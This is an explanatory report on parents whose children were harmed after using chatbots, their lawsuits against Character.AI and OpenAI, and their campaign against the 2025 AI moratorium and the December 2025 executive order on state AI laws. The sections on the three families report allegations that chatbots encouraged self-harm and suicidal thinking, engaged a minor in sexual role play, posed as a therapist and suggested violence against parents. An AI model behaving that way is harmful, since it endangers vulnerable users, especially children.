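# Parents of Children Harmed by Chatbots and Their Campaign Against Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

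## Who are the parents, and which state protections do they want to keep?

In 2025 and 2026 a group of American parents, many of them bereaved, campaigned against federal preemption of state laws on artificial intelligence. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, either because Congress says so or because the two conflict. The most prominent parent is Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer. Her letter opposed the moratorium, a 2025 budget-bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Parents protested again in December 2025 over an executive order against state AI laws.

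The parents argued that only the states were protecting children from companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to hold a continuing, human-like personal relationship with the user. Congress had passed no law on these chatbots, and the parents said a federal ban on state AI laws would remove that protection. Whether they were right depends on which protections existed, when each took effect, and what kind of law it was.

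### Three families and their lawsuits

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users chat with characters created mostly by other users. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men that year in a $2.7 billion deal. She repeated her allegations under oath in September 2025 at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Garcia said the chatbots drew Sewell into sexual role play, posed as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist, and never referred him to a person when he wrote about suicide. She also said the company was withholding his last messages from her as trade secrets.

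The defendants argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. The two sides settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The same defendants also settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The documents did not include the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

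Character.AI removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025, a spokesperson told Tulfo and Liu (*States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, 2026). In October 2026 the company entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and put itself up for a court-supervised sale (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Chapter 11 ordinarily halts private lawsuits against a company, so any family that had not settled by then must seek payment alongside its other creditors.

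Matthew and Maria Raine, of Orange County, California, lost their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. That August, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The Raines allege that ChatGPT began as Adam's homework helper, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and encouraged his suicidal thinking. Matthew Raine told senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. He also accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing into one week to release the model before its competitors.

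OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, that he had looked for information elsewhere, and that he had broken the terms of use. Matthew Raine acknowledged in his written testimony that the referrals appeared. The two sides disagree about what ChatGPT should have done when a 16-year-old ignored them. The case is ongoing.

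The third family's child survived. Mandi Furniss, a mother of four from East Texas, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in December 2024 under the initials A.F., and testified to the Senate as "Jane Doe". Garcia called her Mandy at the hearing, and she has since told her story under her own name in Fox News' *Texas mom says AI chatbot drove autistic son toward self-harm, violent behavior*. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), she said that within months of downloading the app, her autistic teenage son was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and had begun to harm himself. She alleges that chatbots encouraged the self-harm, sexually exploited him, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment center at the time of the hearing.

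Character.AI responded that the boy, at 15, had accepted terms that sent disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Furniss's written testimony describes the $100 as a cap, though Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, spoke of it as an offer to the family and Furniss did not correct him. Another family had joined her suit on behalf of an 11-year-old. In October 2025, a magistrate judge allowed the claims of one of the two children back into court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). Furniss's case was probably among the Texas settlements of January 2026. The Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the two organizations that brought her suit, represented all five settling families, KEYT reported.

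Many of the parents who campaign with these three lost children to harms they attribute to social media, not chatbots. They joined partly because they had already spent years asking Congress for help. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that his Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a duty of care on platforms, had passed the Senate 91 to 3 and then stalled in the House. Parents who had watched that happen had little reason to give up state laws for a federal standard that had not yet been written. They also had a more direct interest, because social networks use AI to choose what children see, and a broadly worded ban on state AI laws could also cover state rules for those systems.

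### What the parents asked of the Senate

A parent from each of the three families testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on September 16, 2025. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association also testified. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but none testified, so no one from the companies contested the parents' sworn accounts at the hearing.

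Each parent wanted federal action. Furniss asked for safety testing and outside certification before release, and the right to sue in open court. Garcia wanted age verification to keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots. Raine said OpenAI should guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw the model Adam had used. Earlier that day Altman had announced a plan to estimate users' ages, restrict conversations about suicide with teenagers and let parents set blackout hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025).

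Late in the session, Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that some senators had proposed barring states from regulating AI, and said that without the states "we would basically have nothing." She asked whether any witness thought the proposal was a good idea. "I don't," Garcia said. Raine called it "not a good idea" for a technology moving so fast. Torney had already urged Congress to "protect States' rights to develop their own AI policies." So the parents were asking for both federal and state rules, and whether they can have both depends on the kind of preemption Congress chooses.

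### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can therefore override state rules by statute, and a federal agency can do so within the authority Congress has given it. A president cannot void a state law by executive order, but can use one to direct agencies and government lawyers to work against it.

Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. The federal minimum wage works this way, since states may require more. Ceiling preemption also displaces stronger state laws, so the federal rule becomes the most any state can require. A bare ban on state enforcement goes further because it removes state rules without putting a federal rule in their place, which is what Klobuchar meant by "nothing".

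It also matters which state laws a federal rule covers. Some are AI-specific, such as a statute regulating chatbot companies. Others, such as product liability and consumer protection laws, are generally applicable, meaning they cover AI along with everything else. Furniss's complaint relies mainly on generally applicable laws, including strict product liability, negligence and the Texas statute on deceptive trade practices. She had little alternative, since no state had a companion-chatbot statute when she and Garcia sued.

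A federal rule aimed only at AI-specific laws could thus void a state's chatbot statute without blocking a suit like Garcia's. Much would depend on the wording, and the Supreme Court has ruled both ways. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal bar on extra state "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also blocked injured patients' damages suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a boat-safety act displacing any state "law or regulation" did not block damages suits.

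Even if damages suits survived preemption, losing the state chatbot statutes would weaken them. A plaintiff can often use a company's breach of a safety statute to prove negligence, which is known as negligence per se. Furniss pleaded it using laws against soliciting minors and practicing therapy without a license. A chatbot statute would fit later families' cases more closely, unless federal law had voided it. However Congress worded the preemption, general law would compensate families only after a child had been harmed, and nobody yet knows how well it applies to chatbots. Blumenthal described one defense, that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability. Garcia's settlement ended her case before a jury or an appeals court could rule on such questions.

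Like families, state governments can sue chatbot companies. Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, and Florida became the first to sue OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more attorneys general announced coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

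### Which chatbot laws existed, and when

The Senate voted on the moratorium on July 1, 2025. Here is where the main state laws of that year stood on that day.

| Law | Main duties | Signed | In force | Status on July 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots must disclose that the user is talking to AI, and face limits on advertising in the chat | March 2025 | May 7, 2025 | In force |
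| New York companion law | Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they are not talking to a human | May 2025 | November 5, 2025 | Signed, not in force |
| Maine disclosure law | Businesses must tell consumers when a chatbot could pass for a person | June 2025 | September 24, 2025 | Signed, not in force |
| Illinois therapy law | Bars unlicensed AI therapy | August 2025 | August 2025 | Not signed |
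| California SB 243 | Suicide protocols, disclosure, and protections for minors | October 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Proposed |

Only Utah's law was in force, and it covers chatbots offered for mental health, so it does not apply to most of what happens on a companion service. No state was yet enforcing a statute specifically on companion chatbots. Parents who warned in the first half of 2025 that a federal ban would destroy state chatbot protections were mostly referring to laws that had been signed but were not yet in effect, or to bills still in a legislature. Their existing protection was the general law under which they were suing.

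California's SB 243 came closest to what Garcia and the Raines say their sons needed. Companies must have a protocol for detecting and responding to expressions of suicidal thinking, and must keep sexually explicit material from minors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, *SB 1119* (2026). Minors must also get a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a chatbot. People injured by a violation can sue under the statute, but they would lose that right if federal law displaced it. These duties are modest, and the regulatory news service MLex pointed out in October 2025 that none of the new chatbot laws required risk assessments or audits.

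Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Washington's HB 2225, like California's law, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars sexually explicit or harmful content. Its sponsor, Lisa Callan, told Tulfo and Liu that she would prefer a national rule but worried that one might weaken what her state had done. MultiState, in *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), attributes part of the spread of chatbot legislation to the exception for child-safety laws in the December 2025 executive order.

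Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October (Arizona, Arkansas, Kansas, Montana and West Virginia) were not on that June list. Their attorneys general presumably relied on general law, as the parents had.

### Who writes the state bills

How well a state chatbot law protects children depends on its wording, which the industry has worked to shape. *Six states, one playbook*, published by Transformer in March 2026, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six followed the structure of a law that Oregon's legislature had just passed, with changes that favored companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could let Meta or Google avoid the rules. The bills also narrowed victims' ability to sue, and some left enforcement to the attorney general alone. They also limited when duties toward minors applied. In Hawaii, for example,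 a company would need "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a child.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see." The near-identical exemptions make coordination likely, though they do not prove that Google wrote them. The Chamber itself objects to the provisions on minors. It believes Hawaii's, for example, could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data on what users do, and Bagchi said any check on whether a user is a minor invades privacy. Four of the six states had chatbot laws by June.

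Advocates are circulating their own draft bill, the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, which more than 70 organizations have endorsed. It treats chatbots as products and holds companies accountable when those products hurt people. Garcia and Furniss asked the courts to accept the same principle in 2024, before any state had written it into a chatbot law.

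## Would the 2025 moratorium have voided chatbot protections, and why did the Senate reject it 99 to 1?

In late June 2025, as the Senate prepared to vote on President Trump's tax and spending bill, Megan Garcia wrote to Ashley Moody, one of her Florida senators, and asked her to remove the moratorium from the bill. Without federal rules, Garcia wrote, the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). She also warned that families would be "unprotected from the harms AI poses" (Harrison Dupré, *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*).

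Another parent made the same appeal in an article for Fox News. The parent's son, Mason, died by suicide at 16 in November 2022, after TikTok had sent him videos urging self-harm. No chatbot was involved, and the three state laws the parent named as endangered all concern social media. The moratorium covered automated systems that produce a "recommendation", so it could well have reached two of them, New York's limits on algorithmic feeds and Utah's limits on recommending minors' accounts. The argument that it would have reached the third, a Florida law on children's access to harmful material, is weaker.

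Child-safety groups sent two joint letters. On June 27, about 140 organizations told congressional leaders that the measure would wipe out nearly every state AI law, including rules on sexualized AI companions. The signers included the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Mandi Furniss, and foundations named after children who had died. More than 130 groups sent the second letter on June 30, after the measure's text had changed.

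The parents and their allies claimed that the moratorium would void states' chatbot statutes and that companies would escape all accountability, including lawsuits. New York's companion law, signed but not yet in force, is a good test of the claim about statutes, and a product liability suit like Garcia's tests the claim about accountability. Whether each claim holds depends on which of three texts one reads.

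### The House's ten-year bar

The House passed its version of the moratorium on May 22, 2025. Under that version, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" for ten years any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text is archived in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025).

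The moratorium would have let states keep passing AI laws but barred them from enforcing those laws, including ones already on the books. Many reports got this wrong, among them Harrison Dupré's, which described a ban on "passing any AI regulation". Supporters understood that the moratorium covered existing laws. The National Retail Federation endorsed a pause on "both future and existing" state laws, in a statement that Senator Ted Cruz's staff reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. An earlier draft of the moratorium, which Hung (2026) quotes, had slightly different wording but also used the verb "enforce". Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, already in force, would have become unenforceable the day the president signed the bill.

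The House text would also have made New York's law unenforceable until the summer of 2035. The law plainly regulates AI systems, since it puts duties only on companion-chatbot operators. The House text exempted laws meant to ease the adoption of AI, requirements in a "generally applicable law" that treats comparable non-AI systems "in the same manner", and provisions that carry a criminal penalty. New York's law fits none of these exceptions, and its penalties are civil. The parents therefore read the House text correctly as it applied to statutes.

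It is less clear whether the moratorium would have blocked a suit like Garcia's. Product liability law covers every product, and in May 2025 the judge in her case treated Character.AI as a product for those claims, according to the Transparency Coalition's *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. Supporters of the moratorium said it left such general laws alone. But the House joined its conditions for exemption with "and", so read literally, the text exempted a general law only if its main purpose was also to promote AI, and no product liability rule has that purpose. The text also listed "civil liability" among the requirements it covered.

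A family would have had good arguments that the moratorium did not bar its lawsuit. A private person who sues is not a state enforcing its law, and the House text used the phrase "law or regulation", which had not barred damages suits in *Sprietsma*, the boat-safety case. The suit would probably have survived, but only after the company had litigated the question, perhaps for years. "With impunity" overstates the effect the House text would have had on lawsuits.

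### The Senate's version and the broadband money

Senate rules stood in the way of a flat ban. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority, and the Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal program of grants to states for broadband. His version added $500 million to the program and required states that took the money to accept a ten-year "temporary pause" on enforcing their AI laws.

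Senators then argued over how much money was at stake. The June 25 text applied the pause to any state receiving "amounts made available under this section". The Center for American Progress (2025), in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions*, pointed out that "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute, including earlier funding. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz's staff described the program as "optional" and said it would not affect a state's technology-neutral laws. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws," which an optional program could do only if every state joined.

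The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, asked for a rewrite, and the version of June 27 bound only states that accepted some of the new $500 million. But the department could still "deobligate" grants to a state that broke the pause, meaning take back money it had already committed. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had read an earlier form of that clause as covering all of the original $42.45 billion. In the last version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), the clause applied only to states that had taken new money, but it still let the department withdraw their "grant funds," with no indication of which funds. Split evenly among 50 states, the new money comes to $10 million each and the old money to about $850 million, so a state that accepted the smaller sum may have been risking the larger one.

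On paper, a state could have refused the new funds. But Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that Lutnick could withhold approval of a state's broadband plan until it accepted them. That was a prediction about how he would behave, but it had some basis. The Center for American Progress noted that his department had already revoked its approval of three states' final plans, and that no state had yet received its full award.

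New York's companion law would have stood if the state turned down the federal money, but accepting it would have barred the state from enforcing the law for ten years. A Florida family's lawsuit would have been at risk only if Florida accepted the money, and even then the exception for general law would probably have protected it. The June 27 letter's warning about losing virtually all state AI laws therefore described the House text better than the Senate's. The prediction in the June 30 letter that many states with AI laws would decline such a small sum reflected this difference.

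### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the best-known Republican critic of the pause. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on new text.

The revised text cut the pause to five years and kept it tied to the $500 million. It also spelled out what a "generally applicable law" might be, listing laws on deceptive practices, "child online safety", child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness, along with "a body of common law", the judge-made law behind most negligence suits. This was the child-safety carve-out, but the same sentence required the law to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

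Arnold and Bullock (2025) published their objection in *The AI Moratorium* that same evening. They argued that the condition would probably undo the exception, because a law written to deal with AI puts nearly all its burden on AI companies and so burdens them disproportionately almost by definition. They also noted that a comma separates the condition from the list before it, which suggests that the condition governs every item, not only the last. They expected a great deal of litigation whichever reading prevailed, since a company could probably sue to block enforcement.

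Cantwell went further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, where she called the text "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation" and listed chatbot bills in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina that could not take effect. She also said that parents and school districts suing social media companies would have to prove that the laws they relied on were not unduly burdensome. This was a guess, because the text did not assign the burden of proof.

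The R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, took the opposite view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that general law had been exempt all along and that the new list only made this clearer. It expected states to abuse the exception by passing AI rules under general-sounding names. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also thought the longer list made Blackburn's favored laws safer, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

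Arnold and Bullock make the stronger argument because they explain what the condition does to the list, whereas R Street mostly denied that it would cause trouble. But their disagreement matters less for chatbot laws than it seems. R Street was defending an exemption for general laws, and New York's statute is not a general law on any reading, because it applies only to AI. A court might not have counted it as a child-safety law either, since it protects users of every age, and its whole burden falls on chatbot operators. Had New York taken the money, it probably could not have enforced the law until the middle of 2030. California's SB 243, then still a bill, has special rules for minors and so a better claim to the child-safety label, but it would have met the same objection about burden.

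The compromise may have been a step backward for lawsuits. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, objected that companies could now resist even long-standing common law by claiming an undue burden. Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that common law would burden AI disproportionately, since it applies to everyone. That reasoning holds for disproportionate burdens, but the text said "undue *or* disproportionate", so a company facing a large verdict over a child's death could have called the verdict undue. Garcia would still have had a strong case, but she would also have had to defeat the undue-burden argument, which the House text did not explicitly provide for.

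### From the deal to the vote

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday, June 30, child-safety groups, unions and consumer advocates attacked it, and Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey filed an amendment to remove the pause entirely. Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis said on Bannon's right-wing podcast that tech lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the text. That night Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Cantwell in a new amendment to strike the pause. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most."

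The Senate reached the issue after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an all-night series of votes. According to the Congressional Record, Cruz called up the compromise, complained that "the other side backed out" of a deal that would have "passed easily", and withdrew it. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how anyone voted, because "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn asked for a roll call. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the pause, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote.

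Tillis did not explain on the floor why he voted to keep the moratorium. He opposed the budget bill as a whole, and two days before the vote he had said that his decision to retire gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Neither fact explains his vote on the moratorium.

### How many senators opposed preemption?

Judging by what senators had said before the night of the vote, far fewer than 99 opposed the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* listed three Republican senators on record against it in late June: Blackburn, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Reason adds Rand Paul of Kentucky. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, that makes 51.

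That was also the smallest number that could win, because a tied amendment fails. An attempt to strike a school-voucher credit had failed 50 to 50 earlier in the same session. By this count, Blackburn's deal with Cruz left the opponents one vote short, and her withdrawal from it restored their majority. The margin may have been slightly wider, because Susan Collins of Maine also joined the effort to strike the moratorium. Still, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, said that hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived."

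After Cruz gave up, a vote to keep the pause could achieve nothing, and opponents could have called it a vote against children in any future campaign. Cruz himself voted to strike the pause, so the tally is weak evidence of what senators believed. They struck the ten-year version tied to BEAD and never voted on the five-year compromise or the House's flat ban. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked the ten-year version because it put broadband grants or their own states' AI laws at risk. A senator with either objection could still favor a national rule that displaced state laws.

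Senator Marsha Blackburn objected to preempting state laws without a federal law to replace them. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, she said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act". Cantwell also welcomed the moratorium's defeat, partly because it left room for a federal framework.

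### Who changed the outcome?

The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Like the parents, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, by the count of Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. State lawmakers also sent a letter opposing it in early June, signed by 260 Republicans and 259 Democrats, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

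The evidence of influence is strongest for these state officials, because Blackburn named them when she explained on the floor why the compromise had failed. She regretted that it did not protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and she also mentioned House members who had raised concerns. Governors and attorneys general of a senator's own party can hurt the senator politically at home in ways that advocacy groups rarely can. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led the governors' letter, publicly credited Blackburn with the win.

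Populist conservatives also have a good claim to credit for the moratorium's defeat. Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and, by his own account, texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. The texts may have had little effect, since Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". The judgment of Adam Thierer of R Street is more persuasive, because he first proposed the moratorium and had no reason to flatter its opponents. He told the Associated Press, in *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*, that hostility to Big Tech among Republicans "was the differentiating factor."

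The evidence for the parents' influence is weaker. Moody voted to strike the pause, but so did nearly every senator, so her vote is not evidence that Garcia's letter swayed her. In her statement, Blackburn mentioned parents among the people she had worked with against Big Tech, and on the floor she listed children first among those the states were protecting. The June 30 letter from the child-safety groups also reached senators the day she changed her mind. These facts are consistent with the parents having influenced her, but equally consistent with her having listened to governors and used the parents' cause to explain her decision.

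The parents and child-safety groups probably played a real but secondary part. Republican officials and activists made it safe for Republican senators to defy the White House's advisers, and probably supplied the votes. The parents and child-safety groups made the carve-out a central issue and helped show quickly that it was weak. Without their efforts, Blackburn might have kept a deal that already gave her most of what she had asked for.

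Supporters of preemption did not treat the 99 to 1 vote as final. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said afterward, "We're still gonna work it," and Inside Privacy reported that he still hoped for federal preemption.

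## Does the executive order of December 2025 spare child-safety laws?

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Lawmakers who dislike one provision of the NDAA usually have to accept it or vote against the whole bill, so a measure that might fail alone has a better chance there. The new language would again have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

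Opponents answered with letters. About 255 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), which cited chatbots' sexual conversations with minors and argued that without AI-specific laws, state regulators would learn too little about how AI systems work to enforce even their general laws. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that more than 290 state lawmakers from 43 states sent their own letter, although its party totals add up to 280. On November 25 the National Association of Attorneys General wrote on behalf of 36 attorneys general, 32 from states and four from territories and the District of Columbia. The attorneys general of Florida and Texas, where Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss live, did not sign.

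On December 1, bereaved parents projected messages against preemption at the National Gallery of Art in Washington. A photo caption from Heat Initiative (2025), one of the groups that organized the protest, names six of them: Lori Schott, Maurine Molak, Deb Schmill, Joann Bogard, Christine McComas and Sam Chapman. It attributes their children's deaths to "online harms" and does not mention chatbots. None of the six was among the parents who testified to the Senate in September.

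The next day Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*. He explained that the NDAA needs its own coalition of votes, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the provision "controversial". Both men were describing a shortage of votes, and the letters and the protest may have contributed to it, though neither man mentioned them.

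Hours after the news, child-safety groups heard that the White House was considering an executive order instead. On December 5, 22 groups asked President Trump not to sign one, in a letter that the Institute for Family Studies published as *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). They cited a poll by the institute and YouGov that found Americans opposed preemption by 3 to 1. The letter doesn't include the poll's question or describe its sample. The wording matters because people who oppose simply banning state laws might accept replacing them with a national standard. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, cites what is probably the same poll in the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*. Among Trump voters, 43% opposed preemption, 25% supported it, and about a third took neither side.

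Trump signed the order on December 11.

### What the order tells federal agencies to do

Executive Order 14365 gives instructions to federal officials, not to states. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it policy to sustain American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Officials are to measure state laws against that policy.

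Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on any other ground the attorney general finds. The Center for American Progress traces the commerce argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Character.AI. In *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, the center also cites the Institute for Law & AI's view that the argument would probably fail in court against the state laws named in a leaked draft of the order.

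Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Most state chatbot laws require some disclosure, usually that the user is talking to a machine. The department would have to find that requirement unconstitutional or otherwise onerous before listing a law because of it.

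The list mainly affects funding. Under Section 5, states with listed laws are to lose their share of BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the broadband money left over after states have paid to build networks, as far as federal law allows. Federal agencies must also consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. These could require a state not to pass a conflicting AI law, or to promise not to enforce one while it receives the grant. The Senate's moratorium had set similar conditions, but only on broadband money.

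Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding, within 90 days of the Commerce list, on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Section 8, the only section that contains the child-safety exception, directs two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a law preempting state AI laws.

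None of these instructions voids a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, the two commissions can preempt only where Congress has authorized them to, and the recommendation has no effect until Congress passes a bill. Withholding money can pressure a state without a court's permission, but the state's law stays in force and the state can sue to recover the money. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) rightly criticized headlines that Trump had "blocked states from passing AI laws". A few days later, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told a discussion at Florida Atlantic University that an order "can't block the states", The Capitolist reported.

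### Does the exception cover lawsuits and funding?

Section 8(b) says that the recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety protections. It lists two other protected subjects, data centers and states' own use of AI, and allows for others. It does not mention the task force, the Commerce list, the funding conditions or the two commissions. It also does not bind Congress, which can preempt child-safety laws whatever the White House recommends.

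Many people took the exception to be broader. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the order "only permits" states to pass stricter laws than the federal framework on child safety and a few other topics. That is wrong because states do not need the president's permission to legislate, and the federal framework did not yet exist. DeSantis understood that an order could not block states, but still told his audience that this one "doesn't prevent child safety".

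David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had encouraged that reading. Before the signing he posted that child safety would be protected because "preemption would not apply to generally applicable state laws", and gave the example of laws that make online platforms protect children from predators. His promise did not cover California's SB 243 or New York's companion law, which apply only to chatbots. Mock writes that, judging by his conversations with governors' offices, Sacks seemed to be deliberately misleading Republican governors about the exemption. This is one critic's account, though DeSantis's remark is consistent with it.

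The best argument that chatbot laws are safe anyway comes from Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, she concedes that Section 8(b) formally limits only the recommendation, but predicts that officials will treat it as policy for the whole order. Her main subject is state laws against AI-generated sexual images of children, which burden AI companies little because they mostly punish the people who make the images. That reason doesn't apply to chatbot laws, which impose duties on the companies. Her other two reasons apply to both kinds of law. An administration that sued a state for protecting children would face a strong political backlash, and a small staff facing hundreds of state AI laws would need a reason to skip most of them.

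Pfefferkorn also considers a hypothetical state law barring chatbots from giving minors accurate information about methods of suicide. The law would technically require a model to alter a truthful output, the kind of requirement Sections 4 and 7 target. She expects the administration to leave such a law alone, but nothing in the order requires it to.

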